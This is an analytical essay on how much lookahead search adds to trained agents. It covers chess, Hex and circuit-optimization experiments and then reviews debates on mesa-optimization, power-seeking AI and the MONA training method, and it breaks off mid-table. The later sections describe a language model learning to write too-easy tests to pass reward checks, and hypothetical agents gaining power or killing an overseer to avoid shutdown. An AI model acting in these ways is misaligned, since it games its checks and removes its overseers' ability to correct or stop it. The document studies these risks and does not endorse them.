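Chess experiments show how much of the benefit of search a very shallow search can recover. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. They ran each program in three ways: with only its policy network, with only its value network, and with 400 simulations of MCTS. They measured playing strength in a tournament and also tested the programs on 10,000 puzzles with known winning sequences.

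| Program and test | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Choosing moves with a "value network alone" still involves one move of lookahead. A value network gives a single number for a position, not a move, so the program has to simulate each legal move, evaluate the resulting position, and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe this method as emulating a search of depth 1. The method uses the h-step score with h = 1 and the rules of chess as the model.

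For AlphaZero, one move of lookahead adds 1992 − 1777 = 215 points and the full 400-simulation search adds 2470 − 1777 = 693, so the shallow search provides about 31% of the full search's gain. For Leela, the figures are 126 and 566 points, or about 22%. Each rating has a margin of error of 16 to 25 points, so these shares could be off by several percentage points, but both are clearly below half. Against its own full-search version, AlphaZero with one move of lookahead should score about 6%, and Leela about 7%.

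These shares do not isolate the effect of depth, because the policy and value networks learned different targets. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela, like AlphaZero, trains its policy to predict search visit counts and its value to predict the result of the game. Going from the first column of the table to the second therefore changes both the lookahead and the kind of knowledge the program uses. The full search uses both outputs, so a one-move search that also used both might close more of the gap.

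On the puzzles, one move of lookahead closes about 66% of the gap for both programs, much more than 22% or 31%. But puzzles are an unusual test because each contains a decisive tactic, which the value network may detect as soon as the first move is played. Leela's results are also close to 100%, which leaves little room for a deeper search to improve on them.

Success at puzzles does not guarantee success in games either. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points. The Elo figures are therefore the better guide to how much search adds in actual games of chess.

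### Networks meant to play alone

AlphaZero's and Leela's networks learned to guide a search, so a network trained to play without one might play better by itself than they do. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, with 50 milliseconds of search per estimate. The transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates and played the move with the highest prediction.

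The network reached 2299 in the tournament, about the same as Leela's policy network, and 2895 in blitz games against humans on Lichess. These two ratings aren't directly comparable because they come from different groups of opponents. In Lichess games against bots, its rating was also 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans often resign in positions the network might have failed to win, and that other programs are better at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes.

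The human rating led many people to call such networks grandmasters. Miłosz and colleagues think this goes beyond the evidence, because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. They found a record of only five games outside online play. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a Leela policy network won all five against a human rated just over 2100.

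The transformer's teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2711 in the tournament. The transformer was rated 412 points lower, so it would be expected to score about 8.5% against Stockfish. It had still learned a great deal from Stockfish's searches, since it played at that level even though almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But training on billions of examples did not close the gap, and Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would.

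The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. With several moves rated equally good and no record of which line it had been following, the network could switch from one winning line to another until it made a mistake or the game was drawn. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them were almost certain to win, so their "searchless" player relied on Stockfish's search to finish some games.

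A better training target might have fixed this without search. With a discount factor below 1, for example, a mate in three would be worth more than a mate in five, and the network could learn to rate it higher. But a search that reaches checkmate does not depend on the value function to tell them apart.

Later networks are stronger and need much less computation. Monroe and Chalmers' policy network reached a rating of 2347 with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. The network in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reached 2374, or 2466 with one move of lookahead. Both teams scaled their ratings by assigning 2299 to Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, so the figures are roughly comparable. By that measure, the 2026 network looking one move ahead is about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network can evidently replace a good deal of search.

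However, a better network also makes search stronger. Monroe and colleagues put their network into the full Leela engine, which gained over 100 points compared with using an older convolutional network. Leela versions with networks of this design beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The network's strength also came from search, because it learned from games in which an earlier Leela had searched 600 nodes, or positions, before every move.

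Miłosz and colleagues identified two reasons why learning from those games might be poor preparation for playing without search. Search visit counts are an imperfect guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The positions in the games also came from players that could search, and a player without search will reach different ones. The team therefore trained the 2026 network further by self-play with no search at any stage.

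After about 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 points, with a margin of error of 8.3, and it scored 52% in a 1,000-game match against the original. That gain may be overstated, since it was the highest of many versions tested. A longer run might increase the gain, but so far the mismatch between learning from search and playing without it seems to explain very little of the gap.

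Miłosz and colleagues' tests on forced checkmates show where the original network falls short. It had to play every move of the solution correctly.

| Length of the forced mate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

A longer solution gives the network more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. If the network gets the first move of a mate in five right, it then faces a mate in four. If that position is about as hard as the other mates in four, the network must be finding the first move in roughly 58.0 / 77.2 = 75% of cases, compared with 99% for a mate in two by the same calculation. The network is less reliable when mate is further away, even though researchers have found signs of lookahead inside Leela's networks.

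In 71% of the puzzles the network failed, though, the winning move was its second choice. A search that examined only the top two moves, and followed them far enough, might therefore correct most of the network's errors. This helps explain why a few hundred simulations are so effective in a game with far too many continuations to examine.

### The price of replacing search with training

If training longer and searching longer both make an agent stronger, it should be possible to work out how much of one replaces the other. Jones (2021) measured this for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents of different sizes, all using 64-node searches. On a 9x9 board, he then tested agents from different stages of training with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

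Ten times more training computation replaced about fifteen times more search while acting, down to a search of a single node, which leaves only the network's own choice. In other words, to cut search by a factor of S without losing strength, one has to multiply training by about

S^(1 / log₁₀ 15) ≈ S^0.85

Halving the search therefore requires about 80% more training. Removing a 512-node search requires 512^0.85, or about 200, times as much training. An agent that had trained for one hour would need more than eight days of training to play as well without search. This assumes that each evaluation of the network takes the same amount of compute. If the extra training goes into a larger network, each evaluation takes more compute, so reducing the search saves less.

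Jones had expected search while acting to need much less compute than training and was surprised by how easily one could replace the other. He explained that a search has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve the network over all the positions it may meet. But the result of a search is useful only once, while the improved network is available for every later move.

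Whether longer training or search takes less compute therefore depends on how often the agent will act. Suppose the options are one hour of training plus a one-second search before each move, or 200 hours of training and no search. The extra 199 hours of training is enough time for about 716,000 searches on the same hardware. If the agent will make fewer moves than that, training less and searching more takes less compute overall. A company that runs an agent millions of times a day would do better to train it longer.

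Training is sometimes limited by a lack of data rather than computation. A robot may not be able to collect 200 times more experience, and a rare emergency may provide few examples to learn from. In such cases, search can achieve performance that more training could achieve only in principle. Search still needs a reasonable network to guide it, as Hamrick and colleagues found when they tested agents in unfamiliar mazes.

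*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), on search in language models, discusses whether search while acting is a fundamentally new capability or one that more training could provide. In Hex, more training could provide it, but a lot more would be needed. If the same rate held in Go, replacing a search of 1,600 simulations would take about 530 times more training, and AlphaGo Zero's 40 days would become nearly 60 years on the same machines. Even where training could replace search in theory, it can take too long to be practical.

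Jones's rate of fifteen to ten is a result for Hex alone, and it may not hold in Go. On a 9x9 Hex board, a network of about 500,000 parameters can learn to play perfectly with the help of search, and nobody has come near that in full-sized Go or chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings also rise with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, so that part of the pattern is not unique to Hex.

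### Shorter quantum circuits

Search can also help where there is no opponent. *AlphaCNOT* (Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues, 2026) applied an AlphaZero-style agent to a problem in quantum computing. Quantum programs use CNOT gates, which flip one quantum bit, or qubit, depending on the state of another. These gates are prone to errors, so engineers want to achieve the same effect with as few of them as possible.

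We can treat the problem as a puzzle for one player. A table of zeros and ones represents the circuit, and each move applies a gate that adds one row to another, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The agent has to reach a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, using as few moves as it can. The rules are known exactly, so the model is perfect. On circuits with eight qubits, the agent needed 23.05 gates on average, about 25% fewer than a standard method.

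The team varied the number of simulations on circuits with five qubits. These are the results for the size of network they adopted:

| Simulations per decision | Average number of gates | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.59 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 8.17 | 21 minutes |
| 50 | 8.11 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 100 | 8.05 | 7 hours 51 minutes |

An exact solver needed an average of 8.01 gates on a separate set of 100 circuits. If the two sets are about equally hard, the first ten simulations remove about 90% of the excess over the solver's average, and going from 10 to 100 removes most of the rest but takes more than twenty times as long to train. A larger network did not make up for less search, since a network with 512 units per layer and one simulation needed 9.61 gates on average, while one with 64 units and ten simulations needed 8.55.

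This experiment does not separate the effect of search during training from its effect while acting. The team measured the number of gates during the last 5% of training, and each agent kept the same number of simulations throughout, so the agent with one simulation both learned and acted without search. Separating the two effects would require running the network trained with 50 simulations using only one simulation.

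Another result does isolate the effect of computation after training. The agent's choices are partly random, so Cossio and colleagues could run the same trained agent 100 times on each circuit and keep the shortest solution. This is a simple search over complete solutions, in addition to the tree search within each attempt.

| Qubits | One attempt | Best of 100 attempts | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
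| 4 | 5.29 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 8.16 | 8.06 | 8.01 |
| 6 | 11.50 | 10.97 | 10.64 |
| 7 | 16.15 | 14.99 | unknown |
| 8 | 23.05 | 20.62 | unknown |

With four qubits, the agent's first attempt was almost always optimal, so the other 99 rarely helped. With eight qubits, the extra attempts reduced the number of gates by more than 10%. The extra search helped most on the largest circuits, where a single attempt by the trained agent left the most room for improvement.

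## The dispute over whether trained agents will search precisely over long horizons

In the Go, chess and circuit experiments, engineers wrote the search procedure and decided how long it could run. Many predictions about advanced AI concern agents that would develop their own search procedure, or search far better than today's agents do. On this view, an agent trained hard enough on difficult tasks will compare many plans and predict their long-term consequences accurately enough to find plans its developers never considered. The objective it uses to score those plans may differ from the one the developers intended, so the plan it scores highest could be one they would have forbidden.

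An agent can fit part of this description without fitting the rest. The delivery robot with accurate value estimates has a long reward horizon but searches only one step ahead. A chess engine searches deeply and precisely, but nothing after the end of the game affects its score. The predicted agent would search as precisely as the engine, but over a much longer horizon and in a far less orderly environment.

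### How training might produce a search of its own

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the standard argument that training can produce a search nobody designed. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Training fits this definition, since it usually works by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve its score. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

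A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it was the cap's designer who compared ways of doing so. Similarly, a network that plays strong Go could be searching or applying patterns it learned in training, and its moves alone may not show which.

The distinction matters most in unfamiliar situations. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent would earn full reward whether it learned to search for routes to doors or to red things. In a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers, an agent that had learned to look for red things would competently plan a route to a fire extinguisher.

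Hubinger and colleagues had two main reasons to expect training to produce optimizers. One is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can compress a complicated policy into a very short program. For a maze with 1,000 junctions, each offering two ways on, a list of the correct turns takes 1,000 bits, and a maze twice as long needs a list twice as long. A program that explores any maze until it finds the exit stays the same length however large the maze is. If training strongly favours short descriptions, it might arrive at the general program even when the agent has only seen one maze.

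The other reason is that a search can adapt to each new situation as it comes up. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which they measure optimization in bits. One bit halves the set of options, so picking the best of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits. Training can supply P bits in total, and the agent faces N situations that each need a completely different policy. Giving the agent the ability to apply x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of training's bits, and training has to spread the rest over all N situations. In any one situation, the agent then benefits from

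(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimization, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total as large as possible.

As a made-up example, suppose P is 10,000 and each bit of search leaves 100 fewer bits for training. If there are ten situations, an agent that doesn't search gets 1,000 bits in each. An agent with 20 bits of search, enough to find the best of about a million plans, gets 8,000 / 10 + 20 = 820, which is worse. With 1,000 situations, the agent without search gets 10 bits in each and the one with search gets 8 + 20 = 28. With these numbers, search helps once there are more than 100 situations.

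Experiments on search bear on two assumptions in this model. The first is that every situation needs its own policy. Ruoss and colleagues' network plays strong chess without search in positions it has never seen, which it could not do if this assumption held for chess. One set of learned patterns evidently works for a great many positions, so the effective N is far smaller than the number of positions.

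In their model, Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search works equally well wherever the agent applies it, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm. But the searches that work in practice rely on a trained policy and value function, and in Minipacman they did little to make up for the agent's unfamiliarity with new mazes. This weakens the case that searches of this kind will let an agent perform well in new situations.

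Hubinger and colleagues expected only some trained networks to be mesa-optimizers. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which favours networks that learn well-tuned rules of thumb during training over networks that search when they run. A penalty on running time also favours rules of thumb, and a network with MCTS attached has less need for a search of its own. A memory that carries results from one step to the next favours internal search, because it gives the network more time to finish one.

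They did think that a plain network good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Such networks now exist, so researchers can look inside them for such a search. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) describes his own work doing this as an empirical test of mesa-optimizers. He considers planning the most likely source of existential risk that doesn't involve human intervention, though he thinks such risk is by no means most of the total.

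### From long-range search to power

Even if an agent searches well, its best plans might be harmful, because some things help with almost any ambitious goal. Money, computing power and not being switched off are useful for curing a disease, winning a war or delivering as many parcels as possible. A search that ranks plans by how well they achieve such a goal will tend to put plans that gain power near the top, even if the goal has nothing to do with power. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

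Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, developed this idea into an argument with six premises. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans using models of the world that represent fairly accurately what would happen if they gained power over people.

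Planning is part of the definition because, as Carlsmith later explained, he finds the argument most convincing for agents that run something like simulations. Such an agent can discover that gaining power would help it achieve its goal. He imagines a series of agents that never seek power, followed by one that simulates better and discovers that seeking power would help. An agent could also seek power out of habit, if doing so had earned reward in training, but Carlsmith finds this version of the argument less persuasive.

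Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, asked several people to review the report, including Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. His review, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), illustrates the argument with an autonomous weapon. To be useful, the weapon's model has to predict that certain actions will kill people. It might be very hard to build a sophisticated weapon that can do this but can't predict that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from shutting it down.

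This example requires an accurate and wide-ranging model but hardly any search depth, since the plan is one action long. Evidence that shallow search does nearly as well as deep search therefore offers little reassurance about such a case. It is stronger evidence against scenarios in which an AI system defeats people through a long and exact sequence of moves.

Garfinkel nevertheless found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of Carlsmith's case, and another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, wanted more argument in its favor. The experiments on search suggest a further doubt. The argument covers all the plans that would achieve a goal, but a practical search examines very few of them. MCTS mostly follows actions that its policy network rates highly, so if an agent's policy gives almost no probability to seizing power, its search may never examine a plan that involves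 it. MuZero gives neglected actions a bonus, but the bonus is proportional to the probability the policy assigns them, so only a very long search would reach an action that the policy nearly rules out.

The doubt applies to agents whose training has steered them away from seeking power, but not to agents whose policy has learned to propose gaining resources as a sensible first step. Training on business or strategy games may well teach a policy to do this.

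### Whether gradient descent selects for search

In *Gradient Descent Doesn't Select for Inner Search*, Vendrov (2022) accepts that the shortest program for a hard task is often a search, but argues that gradient descent selects for short programs far too weakly for this to matter. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's.

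Designers usually fix a neural network's size and number of layers before training, so it has the same amount of computation for every answer. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses to compare bad plans is unavailable for recognising good ones directly. He thinks training under these limits may well produce a loose collection of rules of thumb instead of a search. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, this amounts to a low ceiling on x, which they had noted limited computation would impose.

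Vendrov thinks training could still produce search where there are few patterns to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. His argument also allows for control, in which a system steers towards a target without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does. He adds that evolution, the usual example of a process that produced a planner, may be a poor guide to what training will produce. Evolution had to fit the brain's design into a small genome, which favours compact solutions, whereas modern networks have parameters to spare.

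John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose version of the compression argument Vendrov had criticised, replied that this idea of search was too narrow. Wentworth defines a general search as a procedure that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing actions and checking each one is the crudest such procedure. People working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, which Wentworth also counts as search. Vendrov agreed that people work this way but would not call it search, since they may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities.

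The dispute is partly about what "search" means, and the definition affects what the experiments can show. If search means comparing many candidates, the fact that MuZero often learns well from shallow searches with few simulations is evidence against the prediction. Under Wentworth's definition it isn't, because an efficient searcher would need few candidates. Poor performance on new problems would be better evidence against his view. MuZero's failures on unfamiliar robot-arm tasks don't settle the matter, because it also had to discover what each task rewarded, while Wentworth's general searcher would start with a statement of the problem.

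AlphaZero's policy network is hard to classify under either definition, because it plays without search but has learned to imitate search. In the comments on Vendrov's post, *Does It Need to Be Either "Pure Search" or "No Search"?*, Vendrov expected that the network does not search, but thought it might fail in unfamiliar situations the same way a searcher would. Another commenter was sure that it does search, and doubted that the absence of search in Vendrov's narrow sense would matter much for safety.

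The comment identifies a real weakness in using Vendrov's argument as reassurance. If a network makes the same choices as a dangerous search, it matters little that the network itself doesn't search. The danger depends on whether the network would keep making such choices in situations that neither it nor the search had met in training. Li and colleagues' results on unfamiliar Gomoku patterns suggest that networks copy a search's answers much better than its method, at least for one narrow skill.

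### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws a different distinction, between direct and amortized optimizers. A direct optimizer, such as MCTS, works out a good answer to each problem as it arises. An amortized optimizer, such as a policy network, has learned from many solved examples to go straight from problem to answer. The learning takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over all the later answers, each of which takes little. AlphaZero combines the two.

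Millidge thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes an enormously powerful direct optimizer, which can improve without new data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computation to play arbitrarily well, and with more computation its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer has to learn from examples, perhaps millions of games. More computation helps it capture the patterns in those examples better, and its behaviour should stay fairly close to them. Developers could then influence it by choosing its training data as well as its reward, and Millidge thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely than with a direct optimizer.

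He expected advanced AI to be mostly amortized, with some direct optimization, as he believes people are. People act on habit in familiar situations and deliberate when a problem is new and important enough. He was unsure about this forecast and did not rule out that training an amortized optimizer could create a direct one inside it. He thought a fixed number of layers and the lack of a loop would make a powerful internal search difficult. However, a language model takes its earlier output as input, so a search could spread over many passes of the network.

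Several readers objected that the distinction offers less safety than it seems to. One expected developers to find ways of making models search more, for the same reasons that they want capable AI. Another pointed out that people can build a direct optimizer around an amortized one. Engineers have done this in Go and chess, where it improves play, but they would have had little reason to do it in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. Millidge's forecast therefore depends on search adding little to a well-trained network in most economically valuable work, and we can measure how much it adds one task at a time.

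Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has also doubted that powerful AI systems will be optimizers in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense, but he still takes the risk seriously. In the Alignment Newsletter, he used Carlsmith's argument to estimate a 3% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, then raised the estimate to about 4%. Carlsmith's estimate was 5%, and Shah attributed most of the difference to his greater optimism about remedies.

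These positions are compatible, because an agent can foresee that power would be useful without storing an explicit objective and scoring a list of plans against it. To test Shah's doubt, researchers would have to look inside the network for such an objective and a procedure that uses it, because skilled behaviour would not be enough evidence of either.

### Two senses of "planning"

In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* (Carlsmith, December 2021), Garfinkel compared AlphaGo with and without its tree search to discuss what planning is. The version with search simulates the results of different moves and uses them to choose, which he called planning. The version without search did not seem to him to do anything like this, even if it played just as well. He added that giving it more time to think and get a better move was not possible.

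Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, asked whether the network might be running simulations internally. He thought that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would do so, because the simplest circuit that scored well would be one that simulates. Garfinkel doubted this version of the compression argument. He distinguished a strict sense of planning, in which a system can keep improving a decision without further learning, from a looser one, in which a single pass through the network does something roughly equivalent to a search. He thought a network could plan in the loose sense, but only with a huge number of layers. Kokotajlo agreed that eight layers seemed too few, and noted that people deliberate for seconds or minutes at something like 100 sequential steps per second, or about 6,000 steps in a minute.

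Another commenter thought Garfinkel overestimated how many layers a network would need, since it can use the same layers repeatedly. The commenter also argued that search doesn't add very much, because a relatively small number of nodes already provides much of the benefit, and cited Jones's results in Hex as evidence that training can replace search at a favourable rate.

The evidence only partly supports this comment. A little search often helps a lot, but in chess one move of lookahead fell well short of a full search, and even by Jones's account, replacing a long search takes far more training. Whether a network of realistic depth could do a useful search in one pass depends on how much search the task requires, so Garfinkel's doubt is more reasonable for Go than for Ms. Pacman.

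Carlsmith replied that he meant planning in the loose sense, in which an agent plans if something like simulations take place and help determine what it does. He took Garfinkel to also require that the simulations improve the agent's policy. To test for this, he suggested giving an agent the same input twice and checking whether it does better the second time because of the simulations it ran the first time.

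Carlsmith's test doesn't quite match AlphaGo, Garfinkel's model of a planner. AlphaGo would fail the test after training, because its searches no longer improve its policy. Improving a decision by searching longer is a different ability from learning from the search. AlphaGo has the first whenever it searches, but it has the second only during training.

The two abilities raise different concerns. Carlsmith agreed that an agent able to improve its own policy without new data would be more dangerous, because its behaviour could change unexpectedly. He also agreed that it would be worrying if someone could make an agent much more capable by turning up a single setting, such as search depth, but he considered this a separate concern because an agent of either kind might or might not have such a setting. The experiments on search while acting measure how much turning up this setting improves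 an agent, which varies greatly between domains.

Carlsmith cared mainly about planning in the loose sense, because loose planning is enough for an agent to notice that power would be useful. If he is right, the finding that search adds little after training does not refute his argument. The network could still be running simulations that no one programmed, so the relevant evidence is the evidence on internal planning.

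Garfinkel's doubts about planning also had less effect on his overall estimate than one might expect. The reviewers gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 30% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% | 15% |
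| Some deployed systems seek power with very serious effects | 65% | 50% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| All six | 5% | 0.4% |

Both men gave 80% to the premise that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that plan. They differed most on how hard such systems would be to align and how soon they would arrive. The dates behind the first row are outdated, since AI has advanced a great deal since 2021. The table still shows that a person can doubt much of the theory of planning and expect companies to build planners anyway.

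Garfinkel raised another possibility, which the experiments on single agents don't address. A large automated company might consist of many AI systems that each do a limited job, and the company as a whole might plan even if none of its parts did much planning. He thought that how the parts fit together would then matter more than how developers trained each one. He was more optimistic about this kind of world, partly because keeping people involved seemed more likely to work. Carlsmith agreed that the distinction could be important. He said that Google is an agent in some sense, but that treating it as one very large human would often lead to wrong predictions about its behaviour.

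### Planning in an unpredictable world

Even an agent that searches perfectly can't plan well if it can't predict what will happen. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this their central argument in *AI Will Change the World, but Won't Take It Over by Playing "3-Dimensional Chess"* (2022), where they compared long-range planning to weather forecasting. A sophisticated forecast is much better than a crude one for tomorrow, but for a day several months away both do little better than the seasonal average. They expected the advantage of superior intelligence to shrink similarly as plans get longer. If so, an AI system with long-term goals would have no great strategic advantage over people who used AI tools for short-term tasks.

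Small prediction errors compound over long horizons. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 100 steps entirely right about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Go avoids this problem because its rules are exact and only the opponent's moves are uncertain. The strongest evidence for deep search therefore comes from domains like Go, where Barak and Edelman's argument is weakest.

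A reply under Millidge's post, apparently by Millidge, makes a similar point from experience with reinforcement learning. Small errors in the model grow so fast that a plan followed without revision soon becomes worthless. Practical systems succeed over long periods by replanning at every step.

The main reply to Barak and Edelman is that resources and technology compound, so an agent can benefit from growing faster without predicting the state of the world in fifty years. An investor whose wealth grows by 5% a year will have about 11.5 times the original sum after fifty years, compared with 4.4 times at 3%. An AI system that kept gathering money, computing power and technical knowledge could likewise become very powerful while planning only a short way ahead at any time.

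This seems to me a good reply to the conclusion that long-term goals bring little advantage, but accepting it means giving up part of the original prediction.

The danger it describes comes from a long reward horizon and a sensible habit of accumulating resources. A value function can teach that habit without deep search. People with good short-term tools can also accumulate resources, so the reply also needs a reason why the AI system would compound its resources faster than they do.

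Experiments could test both views by varying lookahead depth and reward horizon separately in environments with a lot of randomness and hidden information. Barak and Edelman's view implies that deeper search should stop helping sooner as the environment gets noisier, while the reply implies that a longer reward horizon should keep helping even then. Hamrick and colleagues' tasks were mostly deterministic and fully visible, so results from them can't settle the dispute.

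### How far ahead training rewards an agent for looking

Researchers have more recently considered the horizon over which training rewards an agent. In June 2026, Shah remarked that training over at most a week favours short-term reward. Ordinary training gives no credit for anything that happens after an episode ends, however far ahead the agent can look. The delivery robot, for example, would never learn to head for the office if every episode ended after two moves.

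That doesn't guarantee that the agent will be indifferent to later events. An agent that learns to pursue profit in week-long episodes might keep pursuing it for a year if left running, just as the agent in the maze might keep pursuing red things. One commenter under Vendrov's post expected that a goal simple enough for training to favour would probably also concern the world outside the episode. Experimenters could test this by offering agents a choice between a reward within the usual episode length and a larger one beyond it.

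Developers can also shorten the horizon deliberately. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Shah, proposed a way to do so in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to all the discounted rewards that follow it. MONA reinforces it according to

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

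where the overseer, a person or another AI system, judges how useful the action is likely to be later on. The results of later steps don't feed back into the reward for earlier ones.

At the robot's junction, turning left earns 2 points immediately and turning right earns nothing. An overseer who knows about the office could add 4 points of approval for turning right, and the robot would learn to go that way. If a key in the corridor let the robot register the same parcel repeatedly, ordinary training could teach it to fetch the key, because that training counts the extra rewards that come later. Under MONA, fetching the key earns nothing unless the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who saw no good reason to fetch it would not approve.

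In one of the team's experiments, a language model first wrote tests and then wrote the code to be tested, earning reward if the code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, which made it easier for the code to pass. MONA removed this incentive because the reward for the tests no longer depended on whether the code passed them.

With MONA, the agent loses any good long-term strategy whose early steps the overseer fails to appreciate. Some of AlphaGo's best moves looked like mistakes to experts when it played them, and an overseer who agreed would have trained it not to play them. MONA also does not prevent cheating that earns reward within a single step. It shortens the reward horizon without limiting lookahead depth. The agent may still be able to think many moves ahead, but training no longer rewards it for using that ability in ways the overseer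 would not endorse.

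## How much each further step of lookahead is worth

An agent can also do the reverse of MONA, looking only one step ahead while pursuing rewards thousands of steps away. If its value function is exact, one step of lookahead is as good as a search of any depth. In practice, value functions contain errors, and each further step of lookahead reduces the harm those errors can do. The guaranteed reduction per step is small, but in some tasks one more step determines whether the agent succeeds.

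### One step under exact values

Let V*(s) be the largest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from situation s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γV*(s′)]

Here s′ is the situation that action a leads to, and where chance plays a part the equation averages over the possible outcomes. The expression in brackets is the lookahead score at depth 1, so an agent that searches one step ahead with V* picks an action that achieves the maximum. Its first choice therefore gives V*(s₀) = r₀ + γV*(s₁), its second gives V*(s₁) = r₁ + γV*(s₂), and substituting one into the other gives

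V*(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V*(s₂)

After n steps, the leftover term is γⁿV*(sₙ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. The agent's discounted rewards therefore add up to V*(s₀), the most any policy could earn, so searching deeper cannot increase the return.

"Exact" here means exact about the best possible behaviour. A value function can be perfectly accurate about the agent's current behaviour and still lead it to choose badly. Suppose the delivery robot always goes left at the junction and always turns back if it is in the corridor. With γ = 0.9, the near half of the corridor is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to this robot. At the junction it scores the right turn at 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, less than the 2 it gets for going left, so it never learns about the office.

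### The bound and the exchange rate

Now suppose that the model is exact but each value estimate can be wrong by up to e. In a one-step search, the error can raise the score of a bad action by γe and lower the score of the best one by γe, so the agent may choose an action that is 2γe worse than the best. It can make a mistake of this size at every step, and the discounted total is

2γe + γ(2γe) + γ²(2γe) + … = 2γe / (1 − γ)

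*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* credits this result to Singh and Yee. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* supplies the step that extends it to deeper searches: an h-step search picks the same action as a one-step search whose value function has already had h − 1 steps of lookahead applied to it. Each of those steps replaces an estimate with an exact reward plus a discounted later estimate, which multiplies the largest possible error by γ. The improved values are therefore wrong by at most γʰ⁻¹e, and putting this in place of e gives

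loss ≤ 2γʰe / (1 − γ)

Each extra step of lookahead multiplies the bound by γ, while halving the value error halves the bound. To halve the bound through search instead, an agent needs n extra steps, where γⁿ = 1/2, so n = ln 2 / ln(1/γ). This is about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 at γ = 0.99, and 231 at γ = 0.997, the value MuZero uses for Atari.

For each depth, the next table gives the bound as a percentage of its value at depth 1 and the number of action sequences an exhaustive search would cover with four actions.

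| Lookahead depth | Bound, γ = 0.9 | Bound, γ = 0.99 | Sequences |
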